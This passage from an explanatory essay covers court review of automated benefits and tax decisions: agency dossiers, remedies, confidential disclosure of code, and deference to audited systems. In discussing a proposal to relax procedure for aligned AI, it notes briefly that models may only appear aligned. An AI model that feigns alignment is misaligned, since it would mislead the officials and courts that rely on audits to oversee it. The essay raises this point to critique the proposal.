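- how often officials actually depart from the output
- which known faults the agency left in place, and why
- who is responsible for the system and who can authorise changes
- what the supplier refuses to disclose

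The agency would also have to explain any settings that involve a value judgement, such as how many errors it tolerates. The dossier would be part of the official record in court, so a claimant could argue that the agency had tested too little or ignored a fault it knew about.

### What a court can order

The usual remedies are to cancel a decision, send it back to the agency, or order the agency to do or stop doing something. Choosing between them is harder when a system has handled thousands of cases. Caputo warns that cancelling every decision could overwhelm the agency and leave people waiting while it decides their cases again, including many whom the fault never affected. If the fault is a missing step in the procedure, the court might leave the decisions in force while the agency corrects it. If the fault systematically denied people a benefit they were entitled to, the court may need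 to cancel all the refusals.

Good records can help a court limit its remedy to the people an error affected. Suppose a court finds that the benefits agency had no lawful reason to count a change of address. If the agency kept each version of the model and the inputs for each claim, staff could rerun the year's claims without that factor and see whose results changed. The court could then order new decisions for only those people. Without the records, it would have to cancel too many decisions or too few.

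A supplier's secrets need not prevent review, because judges can order disclosure only to the court and the claimant's experts, as Caputo suggests. Spain's Supreme Court allowed something similar for the code of the country's electricity-discount program, and this approach would have given the Houston teachers an alternative to abandoning the scores. For wider failures, Caputo adds, courts could order outside audits or changes to how the agency buys software.

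Most claimants never reach a court, and the official who hears an ordinary appeal can usually change only that claimant's result. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, calls for an impartial second look, with remedies that fix both outcomes and rules. The benefits agency could require anyone who upholds an appeal to record whether the mistake was in the file or in the software. If it was in the software, the accountable official would have to find the other people it affected.

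### Deferring to audited systems

Caputo proposes that courts defer to audited systems, because judges can check whether an agency did what an audit standard required. They can't tell whether a model is technically sound, and an agency's explanation may be just a plausible story written afterwards. An agency that had produced the dossier, tested and monitored its system, logged its changes and obtained independent confirmation would earn a presumption that the technical parts of its decision were reasonable. A claimant could still win by pointing to a specific flaw, such as a bias that the tests had missed. Judges would be more sceptical of agencies that skipped the audit.

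The presumption is only as reliable as the auditors. Caputo would combine audit units inside agencies with outside bodies such as inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Caputo says the proposal makes sense only if the cost of audits grows more slowly than the complexity of the systems. Otherwise it would just add more paperwork.

Caputo also argues, while treating the idea as more speculative, that agencies could do without some administrative procedure if technical tests showed that an AI system was reliably pursuing a statute's objectives. Human officials have careers and opinions of their own, and much of this procedure exists to catch them when they pursue something other than the statute's purpose. Getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend is called alignment, and Caputo acknowledges that the methods for it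 are immature, that models may only appear to be aligned, and that a system can be aligned to the wrong objectives.

That last admission is a serious problem for the idea. In the simulated American tax audits, a search for overclaimed credits selected Black claimants disproportionately even when it made no mistakes. A system perfectly aligned to that objective would have done the same, and a review of how well it found overclaimed credits would have found no fault, although Congress had never told the agency to prioritize those credits.

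Abiri distinguishes alignment, which concerns whether a system optimises the right objectives, from legitimacy, which concerns "by what right those objectives are set" and whether the people who live under them accept that authority. Social media platforms gave people far more ways to speak and organise, but many still objected to a few companies making the rules, and better performance would not have answered that objection. Similarly, a claimant who thinks the benefits agency should look for underpayments isn't disputing how well the software finds overpayments.

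These objections count mainly against relaxing procedure for aligned systems. Courts could still defer to audits if they did so only on the technical parts, as Caputo proposes. An auditor can establish that 32% of demands are wrong, that the rate is higher for people who have moved house, and that version 4 selects different claims from version 3. A judge would have good reason to accept those findings unless a claimant found a flaw in them. But an audit can't answer the legal question of whether the Act allows the agency to ignore underpayments or to accept that error rate. Statutes often have several purposes, and no test can show which one an agency should put first.

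The benefits agency could make this easier for a court by dividing its record into two parts. One would contain the measurements, signed by the auditor. The other would contain the objective, the threshold, the action and the reasons for them, signed by the official who holds the power under the Act. The agency could ask the judge to presume that the first part was right, but it would have to defend the second.
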